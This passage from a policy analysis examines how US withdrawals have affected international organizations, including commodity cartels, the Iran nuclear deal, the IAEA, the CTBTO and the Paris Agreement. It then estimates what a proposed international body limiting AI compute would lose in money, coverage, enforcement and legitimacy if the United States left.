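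Studies of withdrawals also leave out threats that worked. After Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, its members sped up their defence spending, and the United States stayed. An organization that could not cope with an American exit has a strong reason to make concessions to prevent one. If the most vulnerable organizations do this, the ones the United States leaves will look sturdier than organizations in general.

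Selection can also make exits look more harmful than they are. A state may leave an organization because it is already failing, and the exit then appears to have caused the later decline. Heinkelmann-Wild's data are especially prone to this bias because they include only institutions that the United States abandoned. Without data on similar institutions that the United States stayed in, we can't tell how many of the 78 that decayed or failed would have done so anyway. In the 2021 paper, he acknowledged this risk and planned further tests for it.

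The data end too early to cover the current withdrawals. The main survival analysis ends in 2014, with an extension to 2020, and Heinkelmann-Wild's cases also end in 2020. Neither covers a period when as many agencies lost American money at once as in 2025.

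## Agreements that needed the leaving state to take part

The ILO, UNESCO and WHO mostly provide services and standards that other countries can use whether or not the United States is a member. A government that bases its safety rules on an ILO convention benefits just as much when the United States is absent. Some other international bodies limit what their members produce, sell or do, and a large state that leaves one of them can do what the remaining members have agreed not to do.

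### Why outsiders gain from a limit

Commodity agreements are good examples because traders recorded the prices and quantities. For much of the 20th century, governments used these agreements to try to keep prices up for goods such as coffee, tin and rubber by limiting how much they sold.

Suppose the members of an agreement sell 80 of every 100 tonnes of a metal and outsiders sell the other 20. The members cut their sales by a quarter, to 60 tonnes. Only 80 tonnes now reach the market, so the price rises. The higher price makes it profitable for outsiders to open new mines, and their sales grow to 30 tonnes. That cancels half of the members' cut, and the price falls partway back. To restore the higher price, the members have to cut another 10 tonnes. They have now lost 37.5 percent of their sales to reduce the total supply by 20 percent, while outsiders sell 50 percent more than before at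 a better price, so each member can see that it would do better outside the agreement.

Commodity agreements have repeatedly lost ground to producers outside them. The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* describes more than 20 agreements and cartels from before the Second World War, not counting oil. Brazil grew over 85 percent of the world's coffee when it began restricting supply in 1905, but higher prices encouraged other countries to plant more, and Brazil's share later fell sharply. British limits on rubber exports from Ceylon and Malaya had the same effect in the 1920s. The exceptions were mostly schemes to sell off wartime surpluses of wool, copper and tin, which probably worked because they ended before outsiders had much time to respond.

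After the war, importing countries joined the agreements too. Members accounted for about 65 percent of world production on average, and the agreements lasted longer, but all eventually collapsed.

### Tin

The International Tin Council ran a series of agreements from 1956. It could limit its members' exports, and it kept a buffer stock, whose manager bought tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high.

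The United States first joined the council in 1976, according to Witzig's *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, a US Bureau of Mines paper. Brazil never joined, according to Rogers's *The International Tin Market and Public Policy* (1990). By 1976, the council had therefore operated for 20 years without either country. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mistakenly call both countries founding members that left in 1982.

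The United States greatly influenced the tin market even as an outsider. By 1955 it had a strategic stockpile of 350,000 tonnes, enough to supply the world for two years, according to *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990). Between 1962 and 1989 it sold about 184,000 tonnes, more than a year's world output. Some economists thought these sales had done more to steady the price than the council had.

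While the United States was a member, it pressed the council to lift its export limits, but producers wanted higher prices to pay for their development. By the early 1980s both sides were acting alone. The United States sold large amounts of tin from its stockpile, and Malaysia secretly bought tin to raise the price. In March 1982 a Malaysian minister accused Washington of sabotaging the agreement, according to Multinational Monitor's *Tin Producers and Buyers Battle on the International Market* (1982). The United States and Bolivia both stayed out of the next agreement, which began that year. Bolivia's mines were expensive to run and needed a high price.

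In 1981 the world was already using only 85 percent of the tin it produced, yet the council raised its target price. To defend that price, members cut their exports by almost 40 percent for three years. Brazil, which had the lowest costs in the world, increased its exports by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes. Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about the same amount. Together, Brazil and the smugglers supplied the equivalent of about a fifth of the world's exports.

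The council's manager had to buy surplus tin, and he ran short of cash. He borrowed from banks against the tin he held, bought more tin with the loans, and borrowed against that, which worked only while the price held. Rogers reports that banks lent 70 to 75 percent of the tin's value. By repeating this indefinitely, the manager could have turned £1 million of tin into holdings of between £3.3 million and £4 million.

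On 24 October 1985 the council ran out of money. Mallory puts its gross liabilities at £897 million, a third owed to banks and the rest to metal brokers. It also had to dispose of about 120,000 tonnes of tin, eight months of world consumption. The price fell from £8,330 a tonne to less than £4,000, and mines closed in many countries. The member governments refused to pay the council's debts, and a rescue plan failed in March 1986 when Indonesia and Thailand rejected it. Indonesia's share would have been £15 million.

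American membership would probably not have saved the council. Governments contributed only 20,000 of the 30,000 tonnes they had planned for the buffer stock, partly because some countries stayed out. The missing 10,000 tonnes would have absorbed less than a tenth of the surplus, since world production had exceeded consumption by about 110,000 tonnes between 1978 and 1983. The United States could have helped more by halting sales from its stockpile, but it had also sold tin while it was a member.

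Brazil's absence did more harm because Brazil could keep increasing production. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that such agreements need realistic prices and control over a large share of production, neither of which the tin council had. A producers' association then tried its own export quotas. Brazil and China, which produced about 40 percent of the world's tin, did not join, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*. Brazil agreed to observe the quotas anyway, but Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* finds that sales from the two countries did much to make the scheme ineffective.

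### Bauxite and coffee

A member may leave an agreement because it is already failing. The exit is more likely to have caused the failure if the trouble began afterward and the departing state was large enough to account for it.

The International Bauxite Association offers stronger evidence that members leaving can cause an organization to collapse. The leading producers of the time of bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made, founded it in 1974. Australia, the largest producer, announced its departure in 1991. The association disbanded at the end of 1994 after losing several key members and running short of money, according to Sehnke's *Bauxite and Alumina*, a US government review of the industry. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas date its end to 1997, but Sehnke was writing about the previous year's events and is more likely to be right.

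Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give Australia 30 percent of world bauxite output. Arcanum's *The world's bauxite production (thousand tons)* puts its share at 39 percent in 1995, when the next two producers, Guinea and Jamaica, together mined little more than half as much as Australia. Without Australia, the other members could hardly have controlled the supply. But Australia also exported many other minerals, and its interests had long differed from those of countries that depended on bauxite. Governments were also losing faith in managed markets. Australia's exit probably ended an association that was already weak.

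The United States was important to the coffee trade as a buyer, taking about a quarter of the world's coffee imports. In 1962 it helped create the first International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota. The United States held at least 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes, according to an early Senate Finance Committee report.

The United States also helped to enforce the quotas. A country that grows more coffee than its quota allows has an incentive to sell the surplus secretly. Under a law that the Senate Finance Committee considered renewing in 1983, the president could block imports of coffee sold outside the quotas, so an exporter that cheated could lose access to its largest potential customer. *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement* (Pieterse and Silvis, 1988) describes the arrangement as a producers' cartel that consumers supported.

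Exporters could still sell their surplus to countries outside the agreement, mainly in the Eastern bloc and the Arab world, and charged them less. American buyers were paying more than non-members for the same coffee. In 1989 the United States refused to join a new pact unless these sales stopped, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Won’t Join Coffee Pact Without Key Modifications*. More than a year of talks did not settle the United States' dispute with Brazil, the largest producer, and the quotas collapsed that July. The price fell by about half, according to *Coffee and Tea* (Schneider and Gallagher, 1994), a report by the US trade commission. By 1992 it was at its lowest in 20 years, according to *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 2015).

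The coffee agreement collapsed because the largest buyer no longer thought the bargain was fair. The World Bank blames Vietnam's emergence as a major exporter, but that came too late to be the cause. Schneider and Gallagher's figures show that Vietnam grew only about 1 percent of the world's coffee in 1988–89. Exporters staying out was not the problem either, because members accounted for around 95 percent of the coffee trade.

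The United States still belonged to the International Coffee Organization, which administers the agreement, when the quotas collapsed, and did not leave until 1993. It rejoined in 2005 and left again in 2018 (Daily Coffee News, *The United States Is Withdrawing from the International Coffee Agreement*, 2018). These exits were at most results of the collapse. The organization has survived them by collecting data and giving exporters and importers a place to meet. It could do this work without the United States, though limiting sales had required American cooperation.

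### The Iran nuclear deal

Australia and Brazil harmed the commodity agreements by selling what they wanted. The United States went further after it left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, punishing companies from countries that had stayed. Heinkelmann-Wild's idea of hegemonic relevance covers such pressure as well as a state's absence.

Iran had made the deal in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and to keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms. In return, the others lifted economic sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran kept to them for about a year after the United States left.

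The United States brought back its sanctions in two stages, in August and November 2018. These included secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for doing business with Iran even when no American is involved. European companies had to choose between Iran and access to American customers and banks, and most large ones readily chose the Americans. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project. It had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing.

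European governments wanted their companies to stay in Iran, and in August 2018 the EU extended a law to forbid them from complying with the American sanctions. But the EU could not force a company to invest there, and a company could always give another reason for leaving. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to less than 500,000 by late 2019.

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX. A European company that bought Iranian goods would pay a European company that sold goods to Iran, and Iranian companies would settle with one another in the same way, so no money had to cross the border. But the system needed roughly equal trade in both directions, and without oil Iran had little to sell to Europe. The three governments limited INSTEX at first to food, medicine and similar goods, which the American sanctions largely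 exempted anyway. It completed its only transaction, for medical supplies, in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

Iran responded in stages, and at first it gave the Europeans 60 days at a time to restore its trade:

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Announced that it would stop observing the limits on its stockpiles |
| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kilograms, then enriched uranium to about 4.5 percent |
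| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site |
| January 2020 | Declared that it would no longer observe any limit on enrichment |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 percent |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent |

The early breaches were small and easy to reverse, which suggests that Iran wanted to bargain. Enriching to 60 percent is harder to explain as bargaining, since Iran began it while negotiating with the Biden administration over an American return. Those talks failed, and Iran shares the blame. Critics of the deal point out that several of its limits would have expired within 10 to 15 years. Even so, this is the clearest case of an exit causing an agreement to fail. The limits were working when the United States left, and Iran began to break them only after it had lost most of what it received in return.

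The United States also lost some of its power over Iran when it left the deal. The deal let any participant restore the UN's earlier sanctions without a vote that another country could veto. When the United States tried to use this procedure in August 2020, nearly every other member of the Security Council held that it no longer had the right because it had left. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure five years later. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The UN sanctions returned in September 2025, although Russia and China disputed this. Iran declared the deal over on 18 October.

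### Inspections without the United States

The United States stopped participating in the IAEA for five months. Israel had bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, and in September 1982 the agency's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials by 41 votes to 39. The American delegates walked out. The United States suspended its participation and its payments, about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, but kept its membership. It returned in February 1983, after Director General Hans Blix had confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

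Inspections continued in the meantime. Each inspected country has its own agreement with the agency, so it had to keep admitting inspectors whether or not an American sat on the agency's board. Inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them. The United States already had them, so its absence did not leave a new gap in the inspections.

The suspension was too short to show how the agency would have managed a long loss of money and technical help. Washington wanted to return because the inspections made it harder for other countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States had no other way to get inspectors into so many of them. The remaining members also had an easy concession to offer, since they only had to confirm Israel's status.

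### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear test explosions. Countries began signing it in 1996, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The rule prevents a ban that binds some nuclear powers and leaves others free to test, but it also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect.

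The signatories built the monitoring network anyway. They set up an organization, the CTBTO, to prepare for the treaty, and it has completed about 300 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves, and test the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The network survives partly because its work does not depend on the ban. A seismic station in one country can record an explosion in another that has never signed the treaty. Governments also use the data for other purposes, such as tsunami warnings. The United States also never left, and it pays more than a fifth of the CTBTO's budget and hosts more of its stations than any other country. The network's success is therefore poor evidence of how it would do without American help.

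Monitoring also cannot replace the ban. Until the treaty is in force, the CTBTO cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test. Only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998, but other countries have held back by choice.

### The Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. The first exit took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days, until the country rejoined under Biden. The second took effect on 27 January 2026. No other country followed the United States out the first time, and none left in the year between Trump's announcement of the second exit and the date it took effect.

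Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A government that thinks the American exit has made its target too expensive can choose a weaker one, or do less to meet it, without leaving. Cheaper solar and wind power also gives countries a reason to cut emissions whatever the United States does. By the logic of the commodity agreements, more countries might otherwise have left, because the United States produces more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases and its companies could gain an advantage if their foreign competitors had to pay more to cut emissions.

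The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, was stricter and set binding emissions limits for rich countries. The United States refused to ratify it in 2001, and the other countries brought it into force in 2005. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011, arguing that a treaty that did not cover the United States or China could not work. Japan and Russia stayed but refused to accept new limits after 2012.

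Countries have stayed in the Paris Agreement partly because it requires relatively little of them, so their continued membership is poor evidence of whether the American exits have weakened their efforts. Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets. Many would probably have been late even if the United States had stayed, since governments had missed earlier deadlines too.

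## What a compute body would lose if the United States left

A compute body that limited the use of AI chips would resemble the tin council or the Iran nuclear deal more than WHO, because a state outside it could do what its members had agreed not to do. The United States also has most of the world's AI computing power. No such body exists, but detailed proposals for one make it possible to estimate what it would lose in money, coverage, enforcement and legitimacy if the United States left.

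### Weekly signatures and a draft treaty

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that he would prefer to make people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, to give humanity time to prepare.

Every new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component, or lock, that let it run only if it received a digital signature each week from each of three international bodies. At least one of them would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for all chips, so nobody could keep one country's chips running and switch off another's. If one body stopped signing, every chip with the lock would stop within about a week. Consumer devices would not need the lock.

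This would take time to set up, because only new chips would have the lock. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI computing power has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would provide about 70 percent of all AI computing power after one year and 91 percent after two. The signers would have to wait about two years before they could make even the smallest cut Buterin has in mind.

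The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the training of new AI models but let people keep using existing ones. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many.

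Training runs above a hundredth of that limit would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, governments would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into data centres open to inspection. The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms let developers get the same results with less compute. The United States and China would initially make up the council that governs the body, and each would have a veto.

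### What Washington accepts

The current US government opposes international governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He said the same at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Common Dreams reported. The White House release *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented rejecting global governance as a way for countries to achieve "real AI sovereignty".

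The United States also wants other countries not to create such bodies. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies before their December summit in Miami. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Kratsios then told the Security Council that he saw no reason to pause AI development, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

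The administration is more open to narrow arrangements. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw possible benefits in working with other countries on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. Two months later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these agreements limits compute or lets inspectors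 into a data centre.

The United States would therefore probably join a compute body only under a different president, or after a disaster that changed the current president's mind. Given its record at UNESCO and WHO, the next president might then withdraw.

### Money

Existing inspectorates give a rough idea of the cost. The IAEA has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year and spends more than a third of it on nuclear inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons costs about €80 million a year, and the CTBTO about $130 million.

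According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so it spends a little over €200,000 on each. A compute body that monitored 1,000 data centres at the same average cost would need about $250 million a year. But the draft treaty requires continuous checks on how each data centre uses its chips, which most nuclear sites do not need. If that made each site four times as expensive, the total would be about $1 billion. The figure of 1,000 sites is a guess, and the actual number would depend on how far governments moved their chips into a few large facilities.

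If the body charged dues on the UN scale, an American exit would cost it 22 percent of its income, or between $55 million and $220 million a year. Under the draft treaty the loss would probably be larger, because only members of the governing council pay. If the United States and China each paid half, the body would lose half its income, and China would be the only payer until other states joined the council.

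Other governments could afford to make up the difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports that annual investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion, so even a $1 billion body would cost only about a thousandth as much. It is less certain that other governments would pay. WHO used to get about $500 million a year from the United States, and donors have replaced little of it.

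A compute body funded by fees on chips would not need to ask governments for dues. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gets more than 90% of its income from fees, mostly from companies seeking patents in many countries with a single application. A legislature angry with WIPO cannot easily cut off this money, because the companies pay WIPO directly for a service they want.

A compute fee would work less well. If the body charged buyers 0.1 percent of all spending on AI chips and data centres, it would raise about $1 billion a year. If 75 percent of that spending took place in the United States, an American exit would reduce the income to $250 million, whereas under the UN scale the body would lose only 22 percent of its money. A company files a patent through WIPO to get protection abroad, but an American company would gain nothing by paying for permission that its own government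 no longer required.

The body could instead collect the fee from chip factories in Taiwan, so that American buyers paid it through higher chip prices. This would protect its income only as long as Taiwan was willing to tax American companies on the body's behalf. Revenue from fees on new chips would also fall when the body restricted chip production. A yearly charge on installed chips, whether or not they were running, would provide steadier income.

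A reserve is a simpler precaution. If the body saved the equivalent of one year's American dues before the United States left, it could keep its inspectors employed while the other members agreed on a new scale of dues.

### Coverage

If the United States left, the agreed limit would no longer apply to its chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. About 77.6 percent of AI compute is located in the United States and 10.8 percent in China, according to Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses Epoch AI's data on 482 groups of chips.

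The 71 percent figure includes these companies' data centres abroad but leaves out all other American owners. The 77.6 percent figure covers only sites with known locations and performance, and American sites are probably easier to find out about than Chinese ones. Location matters more for inspections, because a member state can inspect a data centre on its territory even if an American company owns it. For the American share, 75 percent is a reasonable working figure.

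Let s be the American share of world compute, and let r be the fraction by which the members cut their use. If the United States cuts nothing, the share of the world's compute still running is s + (1 − s)(1 − r). With s = 0.75 and r = 0.9, this is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775, so the world's running compute falls by 22.5 percent instead of the planned 90 percent.

| American share of compute | Still running after the others cut by 90 percent | Actual cut |
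|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 55 percent | 45 percent |
| 60 percent | 64 percent | 36 percent |
| 71 percent | 73.9 percent | 26.1 percent |
| 75 percent | 77.5 percent | 22.5 percent |
| 77.6 percent | 79.8 percent | 20.2 percent |
| 85 percent | 86.5 percent | 13.5 percent |

Stricter rules for the remaining members would hardly help. If the United States has 75 percent of the compute, the other members could switch off every chip they have and still cut the total by only 25 percent.

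The calculation assumes that every member complies, that the United States does not change its own use in response, and that no work moves there. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because companies that could not use their chips in Europe or Asia would want to rent or ship them to America. If half the compute members gave up moved to the United States, the cut would shrink from 22.5 percent to about 11 percent.

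Growth in American compute would cancel the rest of the reduction in less than three months. American compute would have to grow by 30 percent to return total compute to its old level, and the recent growth rate is 3.3 times a year.

Total compute is also a poor measure of danger if the main worry is the most advanced models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If every country except the United States stopped training large models, the leading developers could carry on with less foreign competition. They might lose some compute they rent abroad, but Epoch AI finds that the top developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, so they could probably find more at home.

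If China or the Gulf states built data centres faster than the United States, the American share would fall and other countries' cuts would count for more. China is currently far behind. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling.

### Lithography, factories and memory

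The remaining members could try to limit American compute from outside, because the United States depends on foreign companies to make its most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The draft treaty uses these bottlenecks to keep chips and chip-making equipment from countries that do not join.

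American export controls on China show how well this can work. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Assuming the recent growth rate, a year without new chips would leave the United States with about 30 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. But its existing chips would keep working for several years, so an embargo would slow its growth without producing the sudden cut that Buterin wants.

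The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to impose such an embargo. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, so TSMC would lose its most important customers. Chip factories in Asia also use American software and equipment, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The United States already uses export rules to control some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. It could cut off supplies to a factory that joined the embargo, or penalize the factory's banks and customers, as it penalized companies that traded with Iran.

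Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection. Taiwan would have to side with Beijing against Washington to join an embargo organized by a body that China helped to run. TSMC already has a factory in Arizona, and the threat of an embargo would give the United States a strong reason to build more.

Some chips would get through even a determined embargo. Epoch AI finds that trade data is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia despite American export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. American buyers could offer smugglers even more money than Chinese buyers do.

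As a last resort, the draft treaty would allow members to sabotage or bomb data centres in any state trying to build superintelligence. This threat is not credible against the United States, which has nuclear weapons and the world's strongest armed forces, and carrying it out could start a war. Scher and colleagues accept that any workable agreement needs both the United States and China.

### What happens to the signatures

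Buterin's scheme requires signatures from all three signers. These are international bodies rather than states, so an American exit from one of them would not necessarily stop it from signing. The rule matters more if the United States holds one of the keys or can control a body that does. The table compares it with a majority rule.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | The departing signer stops signing | The departing signer signs every week, whatever happens |
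|---|---|---|
| Three of three | Every locked chip stops | Either of the others can still cause a pause |
| Two of three | Chips run only if both of the others sign | A pause happens only if both of the others refuse |

If the rule is unanimity, any one signer can start a pause by refusing, but a departing state can also shut down everyone else's chips. A majority rule would still work after one signer left, though it makes a pause harder to start while all three are taking part. The members could give the missing key to another body, but they would need a secure way to make every chip accept it, and it would be sensible to set that up before anyone left.

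The larger problem is that the United States could remove the lock, because American companies design most of the chips. Washington could order them to disable the lock on chips in American data centres and leave it out of new chips. A refusal to sign would then stop chips everywhere except in the United States.

If the American chips kept their locks, the members could not shut off the United States' chips without also shutting off their own, including those that supply their hospitals and banks with AI, because the same signatures work for every chip. Buterin chose this feature so that no government could exempt its own military.

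Separate signatures for each country would let the signers punish individual countries or favour themselves, and fewer governments would probably agree to install the locks.

### Legitimacy

Many governments would still accept a body without the United States. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. At the General Assembly in September, the UN secretary-general called for a shared framework for managing AI risks, and Brazil's president called for regulation. Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI alone sets him apart even from Xi.

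In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China and without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Governments are evidently willing to join an AI organization without the United States. But joining an organization for cooperation is much easier than accepting limits that American companies can ignore.

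Under the draft treaty, if the United States left before the council had added other states, China would be its only member. It could set the budget, choose the director-general and amend the treaty by itself. Few European or Asian governments would let a body run by China alone inspect their data centres. The members could prevent sole Chinese control by giving several other states seats from the start, though that would slow decisions, because the council acts by consensus.

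Companies in the remaining countries would also ask why they had to obey a limit that their American competitors did not. Canada made a similar argument when it left the Kyoto Protocol. China would have the most reason to make this argument, since it would be promising to stay behind its main rival.

### Notice periods and lasting obligations

A long notice period helped the ILO by giving it time to plan a budget without American money. Such a long period is harder to justify for an agreement that limits AI. Finke recommends four months, the time the fastest builders have taken to complete a leading data centre. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods shorter than four months.

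Arms control treaties differ in how much notice a member must give before leaving. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the START treaty on nuclear missiles required six, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. At the recent growth rate, the world's AI compute would increase by about half in four months and elevenfold in two years. A government that thought its security was at stake would probably not wait two years, and it could spend the notice period building data centres. The United States has shown at WHO that it can stop paying as soon as it gives notice, and it could stop admitting inspectors just as quickly.

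Some obligations outlast membership. ILO conventions continue to bind a state that leaves, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does not let a state withdraw while it is fighting a war. A compute treaty could likewise require a departing state to keep its existing chips under inspection for several years. This requirement would help against a small country that needed to trade with the other members, but its effect on the United States would depend mostly on American courts and Congress.

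Physical controls would constrain a departing state more firmly than a treaty clause. Finke describes proposals in which states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt the others' work after an exit. Reliable locks of this kind do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect that locks able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready in months. The United States would have to give rivals control over its chips before anyone knew whether it would want to leave, a large concession for a country with a lead.

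Omitting an exit clause would not prevent an exit either, as WHO's history shows, and it could even make the remaining members' position less secure. International law lets a state leave some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks this could apply if a country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking those inside. The United States would have that chance from the day it left, so every other member could cite the American exit to justify its own.

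### What would still be worth having

The best argument for a compute body without the United States is that it could do useful work besides imposing a limit. It could count and inspect chips in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, including those in American companies' data centres. It could also learn a good deal about the United States from outside. Their size and electricity use make the largest data centres hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Records from TSMC and the memory makers would show roughly how many chips went to American buyers. But this monitoring could not reveal whether a particular American data centre was training a new model or running an old one.

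The body could also agree on tests for dangerous abilities and on how companies should report accidents. American developers might follow these standards to sell to customers in member countries, especially if a large market such as the European Union required them. The standards would be weaker than a limit on compute, but they would still be useful if one country ignored them.

The body's readiness for an American return could matter most. The United States has rejoined the ILO, UNESCO and the Paris Agreement, and an AI disaster could change its policy much faster than an election. If that happened, already having trained inspectors, an inventory of chips and tested locks could save the body months or years. The CTBTO similarly built its monitoring network for a treaty that is still not in force, though it had American money and stations.

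Imposing limits too early is risky. If only cautious countries restrict themselves, the least cautious ones will build the most powerful systems, and the compute body's members may have less say over how anyone uses them. The body could avoid this if it started monitoring at once but delayed limits until its members had enough of the world's compute.

For example, if members cut their compute use by 90 percent, they would need to have about 89 percent of all compute for world use to fall by 80 percent. According to the location figures, they could barely reach that share without China and could not reach it without the United States. The nuclear test ban, by contrast, also needs ratification by states whose absence would matter much less.
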